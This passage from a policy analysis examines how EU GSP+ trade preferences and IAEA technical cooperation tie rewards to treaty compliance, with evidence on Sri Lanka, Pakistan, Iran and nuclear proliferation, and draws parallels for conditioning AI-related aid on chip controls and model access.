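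The poorest countries would get full marks on indicators of outcomes without any effort, since a country with no advanced chips cannot let any be smuggled out. Indicators of effort, such as having a testing body, avoid this problem but would require these countries to build institutions against risks that hardly exist there yet.

A donor could deal with this by grouping countries by the AI they have instead of by income. Countries that only use AI in public services would face the assessment indicator. Those with large data centres would also have to show that they enforce chip controls and check who rents the computers. But an agency with MCC's income ceiling would miss many of the countries where these extra requirements matter. The American chip rule of November 2026 singled out five countries for their diversion risk. Indonesia and Thailand are MCC candidates, but Malaysia, Singapore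 and Brazil are too rich to be. A scorecard that decided who gets chip licences could cover all five.

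## European trade preferences for countries that ratify conventions

The European Union also requires countries to qualify before it rewards them, but its criteria come from international treaties instead of a scorecard. Since 1971 it has charged lower tariffs on goods from developing countries through its Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP). One branch, GSP+, removes tariffs on about two thirds of product categories for economically vulnerable countries that ratify and apply 27 conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. The current members are Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan.

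The EU's normal duty on clothing, for example, is usually 12 per cent. Standard GSP, which poorer countries get without applying, cuts that by a fifth. An importer therefore pays €1.20 on a €10 shirt from a country outside the scheme, 96 cents under standard GSP and nothing under GSP+. A third branch, Everything But Arms, lets the least developed countries export everything except weapons to the EU duty-free without ratifying any conventions.

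The EU tied preferences to treaties partly for legal reasons. An earlier arrangement gave extra preferences to 12 countries, including Pakistan, for fighting the drug trade. India complained to the World Trade Organization, whose judges ruled in 2004 that the EU could favour some developing countries over others only by objective criteria open to all in a similar position. GSP+ replaced the drugs arrangement in 2005. Most developing countries had already accepted the conventions it required, so the EU also avoided some criticism that donors write the rules alone.

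### Ratifying, applying and losing the preference

A government ratifies a convention by formally accepting it as binding. To apply it, the government may have to rewrite its criminal code, hire labour inspectors or prosecute its own police. A donor can check within minutes, in a public database, whether a country has ratified a convention, but needs years of reports to judge whether the country applies it.

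Under GSP+, a country must ratify the conventions before it receives trade preferences, but its application of them is assessed mostly afterwards. The European Union's *On applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026), which governs the scheme from January 2027, requires a country to apply in writing to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The country must depend on a narrow range of exports and have ratified every listed convention without exempting itself from any convention's central duties. It must also promise to apply the conventions, backed by a plan of action with rough dates, and to cooperate with monitors. The Commission turns the country down if it finds a serious failure to apply any convention, relying mainly on the expert bodies that monitor each treaty.

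The Commission then reviews each country in three-year cycles, with at least one visit per cycle. If it has reasonable doubt that a country is keeping its promises, it can open a withdrawal procedure. The country gets up to three months to respond, the Commission decides within another three, and tariffs return six months after a decision to withdraw. The country has to prove that it complied, which should make punishment more likely than if the Commission had to prove a breach. But withdrawal is legally a last resort, and the Commission may spend years in talks before it opens a procedure.

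### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka is the only country to have lost GSP+ for not applying the conventions. The Commission opened an investigation in October 2008, during the last phase of the country's civil war, and the government refused to cooperate. Investigators worked largely from public reports and concluded that Sri Lanka was failing to apply the conventions on civil and political rights, torture and the rights of the child, all of which it had ratified. In June 2010 the EU offered to extend the preferences if the government committed in writing to a list of reforms. The government rejected this as interference, and the preferences ended that August.

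Sri Lanka's GSP+ preferences had covered imports of about €1.2 billion a year. But when it lost them, the country fell back on standard GSP, so its clothing exporters faced a duty of 9.6 per cent rather than 12. Its total clothing exports rose from roughly $3.5 billion in 2010 to nearly $5 billion in 2014. Exports might have grown faster with GSP+, but the government could evidently bear the loss.

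President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government in Sri Lanka did not yield to the EU's pressure, but voters replaced him in January 2015. The new government ratified a convention against enforced disappearances, set up an office to trace missing people and reapplied for GSP+, which the EU restored in May 2017. The prospect of lower tariffs may have strengthened the reformers, much as World Bank conditions helped African governments that already wanted to act.

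The Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1979, which allows long detention without trial, is still in force despite all of this. In 2015, Sri Lanka committed to replacing it. In May 2025 it again confirmed that it would repeal the act, according to *EU-Sri Lanka*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed repeal among the subjects it was still discussing with the EU in 2026. Hiru News reported in *Sri Lanka receives Euro 139 million tax relief via GSP+ in 2024* that the preferences saved €139 million in duty that year. Exporters claimed them on only 69 per cent of eligible goods, so Sri Lanka had less to lose than if they had claimed them on all.

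### Pakistan

Pakistan, the largest beneficiary, joined GSP+ in January 2014. Its exports to the EU have since grown by 91 per cent, according to The News' *EU flags Pakistan's patchy compliance with GSP commitments*, though the lower tariffs may not account for all of that growth. In 2024 the EU imported €7.1 billion of Pakistani goods under the scheme, saving importers €732 million in duty. Part of that saving goes to European importers and shoppers rather than Pakistani exporters. If Pakistan dropped to standard GSP, the extra duty would be about €590 million, assuming all these goods were textiles and clothing. It would be higher if the EU also suspended Pakistan's standard preferences in textiles, as it can for large suppliers.

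GSP+ seems to have influenced Pakistan's ratification of human rights treaties and its reporting under them. Pakistan ratified the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights in 2010, while it was seeking better access to the EU market. It first attached sweeping reservations, then dropped most of them in 2011 after European governments objected. According to GSP Hub's *GSP convention compliance database on Pakistan*, the country's report on civil and political rights was almost two years overdue when the UN received it on 16 June 2022. The GSP Hub entry on torture lists the same date for another late report. An EU monitoring mission visited Pakistan that month. The timing suggests that the mission prompted the filings, though officials may have been clearing a backlog.

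Practice changed much less. Pakistan made torture a specific crime only in 2022, twelve years after ratifying the convention. In December 2014, during its first year in GSP+, it resumed executions after an attack on a school, and it executed more than 300 people in 2015. It has not executed anyone since 2019 and has narrowed the list of capital crimes. In 2020 EU officials judged implementation "generally slow with little impact", as quoted in Custom News' *EU flags no progress on enforced disappearances, anti torture bill, media freedom* (2020).

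The EU's assessment in July 2026 was harsher, but Pakistan still has the trade preference. The EU concluded that Pakistan had "regressed in a number of areas while positive change was limited", according to NDTV's *EU Report Raises Rights Concerns As Pakistan Reaps Billions In Trade Benefits*. A state commission had closed more than 9,000 cases of enforced disappearance without finding evidence of state involvement, and nobody had faced prosecution.

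### Whether the scheme changed anything

All eight GSP+ countries fall short of the conventions they have ratified. In its latest monitoring report, the *Joint Report to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission found that each country kept all 27 ratifications from 2023 to 2025 and entered no new reservations. Several adopted new laws on domestic violence and child protection. But the Commission also found widespread problems with judicial independence, torture and press freedom, and too few labour inspectors to enforce the improved labour laws.

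Independent studies have reached similar conclusions. Jan Orbie and Lisa Tortell (2009) compared the EU's choice of 16 countries to admit to GSP+ in December 2008 with the findings of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. All 16 had ratified the ILO's core conventions, but the EU's choices matched poorly with the ILO's findings on how countries applied those conventions. A 2010 evaluation of the GSP for the Commission, by economists at the University of Sussex, found evidence that GSP+ had encouraged ratification but no clear evidence that it had changed practice.

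El Salvador shows why counting ratifications could mislead. It ratified the ILO conventions on trade unions in 2006, under pressure to keep its preferences. A year later, its supreme court held that the right of public employees to form unions was unconstitutional. The Commission investigated, El Salvador amended its constitution in 2009, and the case closed without the preferences being withdrawn. Ratification led to legal change, but only after the EU followed up.

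The best-known large statistical test covers trade agreements in general, not GSP+. Emilie Hafner-Burton (2005) studied 177 states between 1972 and 2002 and found that agreements that made trade benefits depend on human rights were associated with less repression, while human rights treaties alone and agreements with unenforceable language were not. This supports the idea behind GSP+, but governments choose which agreements to join, and those that expect to behave well have less to fear from strict ones, so the association may partly reflect which governments joined.

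GSP+ may not even be the reason countries ratify the conventions. Bangladesh gets duty-free access under Everything But Arms without having to ratify anything, yet it has ratified all 27 conventions and the ones the new law adds. It had ratified seven of the ILO's eight core conventions by 2001, before GSP+ existed. The comparison is imperfect because Bangladesh will need GSP+ to keep most of its tariff savings once it is no longer a least developed country. It ratified the last core convention, on the minimum working age, in 2022, when the EU was pressing it on labour rights. The scheme may therefore have prompted that last ratification, but Bangladesh had ratified most of the core conventions on its own.

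### The 2026 law and the clause on migrants

The new GSP law, adopted on 17 June 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 and runs for ten years. It raises the number of conventions to 32. The five additions cover disabled people's rights, children in armed conflict, labour inspection, consultation with unions and employers, and organised crime. The law also replaces the Kyoto Protocol with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Current GSP+ countries must reapply by the end of 2028 and keep their preferences in the meantime. The law adds a faster procedure for withdrawing preferences in cases of exceptionally grave violations.

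The most disputed addition now lets the EU withdraw preferences from any GSP country that persistently fails to take back its nationals who are in the EU illegally. The EU can do so only after the Commission has proposed visa restrictions against the country, held at least 12 months of talks with it, and assessed whether withdrawal would be proportionate. For the least developed countries, the clause starts in 2029 and requires EU governments to have adopted the visa restrictions.

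The readmission clause serves European interior ministries more directly than it serves Pakistani textile workers, though the EU can argue that international law already obliges states to readmit their citizens. The clause also makes the original bargain harder to keep. Suppose GSP+ works like the earlier bargain, in which a country kept a commitment that cost it 30 because breaking it carried a 50 per cent chance of losing 100. If the EU adds a readmission duty that costs 40, full compliance costs 70, and the country does better to break both promises and accept an average loss of 50. This assumes that two breaches are no more likely to bring punishment than one. If the second breach raised the chance to 75 per cent, the country would comply with both.

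The EU may also enforce the migration condition more strictly than the human rights conditions. European politicians win votes by returning migrants, but rarely by reducing disappearances in Balochistan. A government that expects uneven enforcement will satisfy the EU on migrants first. Once the EU has withdrawn the whole preference over migrants, it has nothing left to withdraw over torture. A donor that put AI testing and the exclusion of Chinese suppliers into the same agreement would face the same problem.

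### Critics and defenders

Critics accuse the EU of double standards. Sri Lanka, for example, lost its preferences while Pakistan kept them. In 2020 the European Parliament called for withdrawal proceedings against the Philippines, where police had killed thousands of people in an anti-drug campaign, but the Commission did not start them. The EU kept Myanmar's preferences after the 2021 military coup and imported almost €3 billion of goods under them in 2024. In several of these cases, the EU may have been enforcing cooperation with its monitors more than the conventions themselves. Sri Lanka refused to work with investigators, whereas Pakistan receives missions and files reports.

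The EU has withdrawn preferences over rights violations only four times since the 1990s: from Myanmar in 1997, Belarus in 2007, Sri Lanka in 2010 and, in part, Cambodia in 2020. The withdrawals from Belarus and Cambodia are still in force because the EU believes the violations continue. By that account, 19 years without preferences have not made Belarus comply. The EU's imports from Cambodia under the remaining preferences were €4.2 billion in both 2019 and 2024, so the partial withdrawal left most of the trade in place.

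A harsher penalty would hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Clothing makes up 59 per cent of trade under the GSP, and many of the people who sew it are low-paid women. The new law requires the Commission to study the social and economic effects before it withdraws a preference. This protects workers, but a government with many such workers in its country can also infer that the EU will hesitate to withdraw its preferences.

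Defenders reply that the threat can work without the EU carrying it out. After the July 2026 assessment, the Pakistani exporters' association PHMA advised its members to calculate what they would pay if the preferences ended, and promised to press the government (*EU GSP+ Assessment Report (2023–2025)*, 2026). In *Pakistan's GSP+ at a Crossroads*, the Institute of Strategic Studies in Islamabad calls the two years before reapplication a "reform window, not a trade cliff" and asks the EU to take account of Pakistan's limited money and administrative capacity. Pakistan has made real changes during its dialogue with the EU, such as narrowing the scope of the death penalty.

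This defence is strongest for laws that a ministry can draft. Factory owners can lobby for those because the trade minister listens to them, but they have little influence over the army and the intelligence services, which would have to end the disappearances and do not pay the tariffs. Kenya's maize reform failed for a similar reason, since the people who wanted the World Bank's money did not control the cereals board.

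### A convention on AI to point to

The GSP+ model needs a treaty that recipients can join and, ideally, a body of experts that reports on how they apply it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must offer remedies to people whom AI systems harm. The convention exempts national security and gives governments latitude in how they apply it to private companies. Parties report to each other rather than to an independent committee like those that supply much of the evidence for GSP+.

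Few developing countries have signed. By late 2025 the convention had fewer than 20 signatories, of which only Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro and Ukraine appear to have been eligible for development aid. All four belong to the Council of Europe. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru helped to negotiate the text and may sign, but most other developing countries can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party. If a donor required ratification now, most African and Asian countries could not comply because the treaty is not yet open to them.

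Other AI instruments have many members but appear to lack binding safety duties. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It opposes mass surveillance and calls for impact assessments, but it is not binding and countries cannot ratify it. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a treaty with 38 founding members, mostly developing countries, but no reported duty to test or restrict AI.

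A donor may not need an AI treaty to address harm inside a recipient's borders. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects privacy and free expression, so the EU can question a GSP+ country that uses facial recognition to track dissidents. In its 2026 assessment of Pakistan, the EU objected to internet shutdowns and vague cybercrime laws on similar grounds. The GSP+ conventions are of little use against chip smuggling or foreign criminals who exploit a poorly protected model. Nuclear suppliers can cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no comparable treaty covers dangerous AI capabilities.

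The EU is unlikely to add an AI convention soon. The Commission must report on the new law by 1 January 2033 and may then re-examine the list of conventions, according to a European Parliament summary. Legislators could amend the law earlier, but the last revision took almost five years from proposal to adoption. Like MCC's scorecard, the scheme would miss countries that matter for chip security, since Indonesia leaves the GSP in January 2027 and Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are already outside it.

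## IAEA technical cooperation as a reward for forgoing nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, sets out both a commitment and the reward for it, whereas the European scheme rewards countries for treaties that most of them had joined for other reasons. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard for developing countries. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other governments regard that promise as part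 of what they received in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

Almost every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Article IV of the NPT doesn't specify how much help countries should get or who must provide it. The closest thing to a regular reward is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. The agency began work in 1957, a few years after President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under the slogan "Atoms for Peace". The programme's rules come from the agency's statute, which governments wrote more than a decade before the NPT.

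### What the programme pays for

Most IAEA technical cooperation is for purposes other than electricity, such as training hospital staff to diagnose and treat patients with radioactive materials, helping farmers control pests, and tracing groundwater with isotopes. The agency also advises on radiation protection, nuclear safety and nuclear power. It provides equipment, experts, fellowships and visits to foreign laboratories, but seldom cash.

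In *Who Gets What from IOs*, the political scientist Anna Getmansky analysed who received IAEA technical cooperation between 2004 and 2012. She found that about 80 per cent of the agency's members got some each year. Those that got none were mostly rich, although Poland was among the ten largest recipients. Countries with middling resources were most likely to take part, but among those that did, poorer ones received more. In any given year, a member had about a 13 per cent chance of receiving help with nuclear engineering or the fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel after use.

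Members pay for the programme through voluntary contributions, with a target for each country. The United States supplied 25 per cent of the fund in those years, Japan 16 per cent, Germany 8 per cent and China 2 per cent.

The sums are small. National projects cost about $499 million over the nine years (in 2009 dollars), only slightly more than the Millennium Challenge Corporation's one grant to Mali. The average recipient got about $400,000 a year, which might pay for a few fellowships and some laboratory equipment. The target for contributions has since risen to just under €100 million a year, which is still small for a programme with well over a hundred recipients.

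For a country that wants nuclear power, the treaty's most valuable reward is permission to buy reactors, which cost billions of dollars and which few countries export. Since 1978 the United States has required customers for major nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those supplied by other countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992. As with the chip licences for the Gulf states, the buyer pays full price and the supplier's leverage is its power to refuse the sale. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had rejected the treaty and tested bombs in 1974 and 1998. An important enough country could thus get the treaty's main commercial benefit without joining it.

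### Whether the aid is conditional

The IAEA's formal conditions on assistance apply more to projects than to countries. Article III.C of the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* bars the agency from making assistance depend on political, economic, military or other conditions "incompatible with the provisions of this Statute". But the statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. If a country breaks its safeguards obligations, the IAEA's governing board may curtail or suspend assistance.

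*The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979) sets out the IAEA's detailed rules. Every member is eligible, whether or not it has joined the NPT, and the requesting government defines what it needs. The government must use the help peacefully and may not use it for work on any nuclear explosive device, including one described as peaceful, as India described its 1974 test.

The agency's help requires safeguards only where it makes a "substantial contribution" to a project in one of four fields: enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water and handling plutonium. Agency staff judge case by case whether a contribution is substantial. Enrichment and reprocessing matter most because they can yield the material for a bomb. A country that already has a suitable safeguards agreement needs no new one. Any other country must conclude one before the help arrives,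 but it covers only the materials and facilities that use the technology.

A government can therefore receive IAEA help with breeding better rice while it makes nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan have all been eligible on these terms. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, calculated that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had received more than $55 million from the programme since 1997. The United States listed all four as sponsors of terrorism at the time and, as the programme's largest donor, paid for part of this aid.

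The rules are weakest on the transfer of knowledge. They exempt training courses, conferences and publicly available information from safeguards. Fellowships and scientific visits normally don't require safeguards either, but the staff must consult the board if a fellowship or visit would contribute substantially to a sensitive project.

Donors and recipients disagree about what the programme is for. According to Getmansky, developing countries see it as development aid, while richer ones see it as something they provide in exchange for being allowed to concentrate on inspections. This is the same dispute as the one over country ownership, except that here the recipients got their view into the statute.

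Some less formal conditions do apply. Most recipients sign a standard agreement that commits them to peaceful use and, where necessary, to safeguards. The IAEA also favours countries that pay their expected share into the fund. Getmansky estimates that a recipient that paid in full got about 16 per cent more than one that paid nothing. The agency thus has a more explicit rule for rewarding payment than for rewarding members' efforts to stay well away from weapons.

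### When the IAEA cut off help

The IAEA has withdrawn help in a few cases, with mixed motives and little visible effect. In 1981 its members voted to suspend assistance to Israel after Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under safeguards. They were punishing the attack, since Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had not violated it. In June 1994 the board suspended all but medical help to North Korea, which was obstructing inspectors. North Korea left the agency within days.

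Suspicion alone did not stop the IAEA's board from approving aid to Syria. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American officials said had been a secret reactor. A year later, while IAEA inspectors were still investigating, the board approved Syria's request for help in studying a site for a nuclear power plant, despite objections from the United States and several allies. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

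Iran lost the most IAEA aid. In November 2006 the agency's board declined to help it with the safety of a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to producing plutonium, but let other Iranian projects go ahead. That December the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1737, which demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. It also limited IAEA cooperation with Iran to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, plus certain work on light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor.

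The agency's staff then reviewed all 55 projects in which Iran took part or could have taken part. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) contains their recommendations, which the board accepted in March 2007.

| Decision | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 33 | Tests for foot-and-mouth disease; cancer treatment; groundwater around Tehran; safe start-up of the Bushehr power reactor |
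| Allow only activities that pass a case-by-case check | 12 | General training in nuclear science; repair of nuclear instruments |
| Stop | 10 | Planning for more nuclear power plants; a new nuclear technology centre; radiation treatment of cables |

The staff sorted projects by purpose, as the resolution required, but a project's purpose was a poor guide to its danger. They stopped a project on cables and heat-shrinkable materials because it served industry, although it had no obvious connection to building a bomb. They also stopped a regional project that taught governments how to design better aid proposals. But they continued to help Iran run Bushehr, its first power reactor, because they classed that work as safety.

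The Council wanted Iran to yield on its enrichment programme, which needed none of this help. Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, over the next few years. The earlier inequality, p × B > C, explains the result. Once the Council had acted, the chance of punishment, p, was close to one. But the benefit at stake, B, was a set of projects worth perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year, far less than Iran was spending on enrichment. The Council's economic sanctions put much more pressure on Iran.

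Iran asked the IAEA to renew its help after the 2015 nuclear deal, which led the UN Security Council to end its earlier resolutions on Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of those resolutions in September 2025. In principle this also revived the limits on IAEA help, though Iran, Russia and China dispute that the resolutions are back in force.

### More help for states at odds with Washington

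Even if the IAEA rarely punishes members, it may still reward them. To test this, Getmansky measured how far each member's votes in the UN General Assembly were from those of the United States, on a scale from 0 (complete alignment) to 1. She then looked at two things that a state that often voted differently from the United States could offer. The first was its vote on the 35-member Board of Governors, which judges cases such as Iran's. The second was accepting an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to sites and information, including a chance to look for undeclared activities.

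For countries at a distance of 0.75 or more, board membership was associated with a chance of receiving help about 10 percentage points higher. An additional protocol in force had a similar effect for the most distant countries. These countries also received larger amounts. A country like Cuba, at about 0.9, received 27 per cent more with an additional protocol (plausible range 1 to 60 per cent). A country like South Africa, at about 0.75, received 77 per cent more when it held one of the board seats reserved for states with advanced nuclear industries. Members elected to the board for two-year terms showed no such increase in amounts.

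This pattern looks more like a purchase of cooperation than a reward for friends. Friendly governments would accept inspections anyway, so a donor that wants its aid to secure new commitments should spend its money on the others. But Getmansky's evidence of where the help went doesn't show that it caused the concessions. An extra 27 per cent on an average allocation is only about $110,000 a year, surely too little to persuade a government to open its nuclear sites. The extra help could be a courtesy that follows a decision the government made for other reasons.

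The individual cases also have other explanations. The United Arab Emirates received help worth less than $100,000 a year before it signed an additional protocol in 2009, and roughly $400,000 to $700,000 a year afterwards. That year it also signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and ordered its first power reactors, so it needed much more advice. Syria received about $500,000 a year before and during its term on the board in 2005 and 2006, then $1.3 million and $838,000 in the next two years. If the increase rewarded Syria's cooperation, it went to a government that was probably building a secret reactor at the time. Getmansky also had no record of requests the IAEA refused or of countries that never asked.

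### Does the help spread the capability it is meant to contain?

All the bargains described so far risk wasting the donor's money. Nuclear assistance could also do harm, since a physicist who can run a research reactor knows some of what a weapons programme needs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined a data set of IAEA technical cooperation projects since 1972. They reasoned that some kinds of help reduce the cost of pursuing nuclear weapons and so make the attempt more likely. They found that help related to the fuel cycle was linked to governments' decisions to seek weapons, and they describe the effect as statistically and substantively significant. Their category covers nuclear engineering and technology as well as fuel-cycle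 projects other than waste management, so it excludes the medical and agricultural projects that account for much of the agency's work.

Even if fuel-cycle help greatly increased a country's chance of starting a weapons programme, that chance would still be small. Data from a study by the political scientist Nicholas Miller imply that governments started about 15 programmes in about 6,200 country-years between 1954 and 2000, or roughly one per 400 country-years. As an illustration, if fuel-cycle help doubled a country's annual chance of starting one from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent, its chance over 20 years would rise from about 5 per cent to a little under 10 per cent.

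With so few cases, one or two countries can change the result, and Brown and Kaplow's later starting date probably left them with even fewer. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A government that has privately decided to seek a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help first, because the training is useful and the request looks innocent. Getmansky found that countries with weapons programmes were more likely to receive IAEA help in general, though that group included established nuclear powers such as China and Pakistan. A third factor could also explain both the aid and the weapons programme, since an ambitious government with a growing industry may want reactors and, later, weapons. The IAEA's published project list gives each project's title and field but not its cost, so a small advisory visit can count as much as a major transfer of equipment.

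### Bilateral agreements

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

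The choice of recipients makes this finding hard to interpret. In a companion study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers tend to help their allies, the enemies of their enemies, and, if the supplier is a democracy, other democracies. An enemy's enemy faces at least one hostile state, and may want a bomb because of that threat whether or not it receives nuclear assistance. Statistical controls for security threats reduce this problem, but they cannot capture everything a government knows about its neighbours.

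In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann's article. In a book published the same year, Kroenig blamed proliferation on a narrower class of "sensitive" assistance, such as reprocessing technology.

### Why power reactors may restrain a government

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek weapons. Twenty-eight countries had a power reactor in operation or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Five countries began a power programme before a weapons programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor before the weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

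Before any adjustment, countries with a power reactor operating or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 per cent a year, against 0.20 per cent for the rest. The gap shrinks greatly once Miller controls for wealth and industry. Countries with power programmes then had about 40 per cent higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine main models, the estimated effect of a power programme was negative. Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are so rare that all these tests have limited statistical power, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

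Miller agrees with the pessimists that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates two political obstacles. The first is scrutiny, because reactors are easy to see, need foreign suppliers and usually come with safeguards. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated progress in 15 per cent of assessments where the country had a power programme, and in 52 per cent where it had none. They were hardly more accurate about countries with power programmes, since they overestimated those countries' progress about half the time. Reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious, which may be enough to bring pressure on a government.

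The second obstacle is dependence. Most owners of light-water reactors import the enriched uranium that fuels them, so a government that seeks a bomb risks losing electricity. Taiwanese officials faced this choice in 1977, when Washington demanded changes to their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the same decade under similar pressure. Both countries also relied on American military protection, so losing fuel was only part of the threat.

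Sweden's planners had hoped to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of civilian power. By the early 1960s they had decided that light-water reactors with American fuel made more financial sense. That choice brought American inspections and made it harder for Sweden to build a bomb.

These obstacles failed in some important cases. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had power programmes. South Africa used its power programme to justify the enrichment plant that made its bomb material. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities in the region. Suppliers can easily punish countries that depend on them, but they are not always willing to.

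### The scientists who left Yugoslavia

Both sides in the Cold War courted Yugoslavia's communist leader, Tito, and few countries received as much early nuclear help. Yugoslavia got three research reactors and reprocessing technology, and it worked on nuclear weapons for at least 15 years. In 1964 American officials counted it among eleven countries that had or would soon have the ability to make a bomb, but it never made one.

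Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that foreign help contributed to the eventual collapse of Yugoslavia's nuclear programme. Cooperation gave Yugoslav scientists reputations and contacts abroad. Secret weapons work became a bad career choice because they could not publish it and foreign colleagues disapproved of it. Some scientists complained openly, and others emigrated. Hymans also disputes the assumption that recipients absorb everything suppliers give them. Much technical skill comes only from practice alongside experienced people, and a badly run institute may not absorb even what its partners offer freely.

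Hymans chose a case that should have favoured the opposite view, because Yugoslavia was fairly advanced and received help when controls were minimal. It is still a single case, and Hymans notes that the theory applies mainly to developing countries with poorly managed programmes. It applies less to very large countries like China and India, which can lose some scientists and still have enough. Emigrants can also return with sensitive knowledge, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did when he worked in the Netherlands and took centrifuge secrets back to Pakistan.

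### Where the studies disagree

Miller and Fuhrmann contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Miller counts power reactors and Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of which concerned training or research. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Both could be right if training and research reactors spread knowledge without creating much dependence, while power reactors create enough dependence to offset the knowledge. Brown and Kaplow's result also fits this explanation, since their category includes help short of a power plant.

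Fuhrmann and Hymans disagree about the effect of training scientists. Fuhrmann argues that trained scientists bring a country closer to a bomb, while Hymans argues that they often leave or lose interest in making one. Statistical studies have not settled the question. The political scientist Philipp Bleek, using similar methods, could not confirm Fuhrmann's result, and in some models he found that countries receiving civilian help were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek doubted that the help itself was responsible and suspected that the models were missing a variable.

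The evidence is strongest for treating fuel-cycle assistance differently from other nuclear aid. Enrichment and reprocessing directly produce bomb material and reduce a country's dependence on foreign fuel, which weakens both the technical and political barriers to building a weapon. The case against general training is much less certain, and none of these studies gives a reason to worry about isotopes in hospitals.

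### Rewards that make cheating cheaper

A small addition to the inequality brings these arguments together. Let k be the amount by which the aid itself makes the forbidden activity cheaper or more rewarding. The recipient then keeps its word if

p × B > C + k.

In the earlier example, where B is 100, C is 30 and p is 0.5, the country complies. If the aid also makes cheating easier by 25 (k = 25), C + k is 55, which is more than the expected loss of 50, and the country cheats. Offering more of the same aid may not help, because it can raise k along with B. Fuhrmann in effect argues that k is large even for ordinary help. Miller answers that reactors raise p through scrutiny and B through fuel imports, and Hymans thinks that k can be negative. A donor can't take back knowledge, so once the training is over, B falls towards zero while k stays the same.

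For AI, the size of k depends on what the donor provides and what it wants the recipient not to do. Teaching civil servants to buy and assess AI systems resembles the IAEA's hospital projects, since it adds almost nothing to a country's ability to cause harm. A course in defending computer networks is more like fuel-cycle help, because people who learn to find software weaknesses can also exploit them. The IAEA's rules would exempt a comparable training course from safeguards, so they are a weak precedent for donors. Brain drain could limit the danger, as in Yugoslavia, since AI engineers are in demand abroad, but it would also defeat the purpose of the aid.

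Big data centres resemble power reactors in that they are hard to hide and their owners depend on foreign suppliers for replacements. But it is harder to inspect how chips are used. Reactor fuel usually contains under 5 per cent of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, against about 90 per cent in weapons material, and nuclear inspection has been feasible because inspectors can measure the difference. Chips have no equivalent physical property, and the same ones can run a crop-disease model and help to write malicious software. By counting chips, an inspector can learn whether any have gone missing, but little about their use.

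Open-weight models are the worst fit for this kind of bargain. Downloading one is like receiving a reactor with a lifetime's fuel, because the donor has nothing left to withdraw, and the recipient can strip out the model's protections. A proprietary model on the supplier's own servers is closer to a reactor on leased fuel. The supplier can watch for misuse and cut off access, so p and B stay high. Hosted access would be the safer inducement where the donor fears what the recipient might do, although governments that want to control their own AI will value it less.

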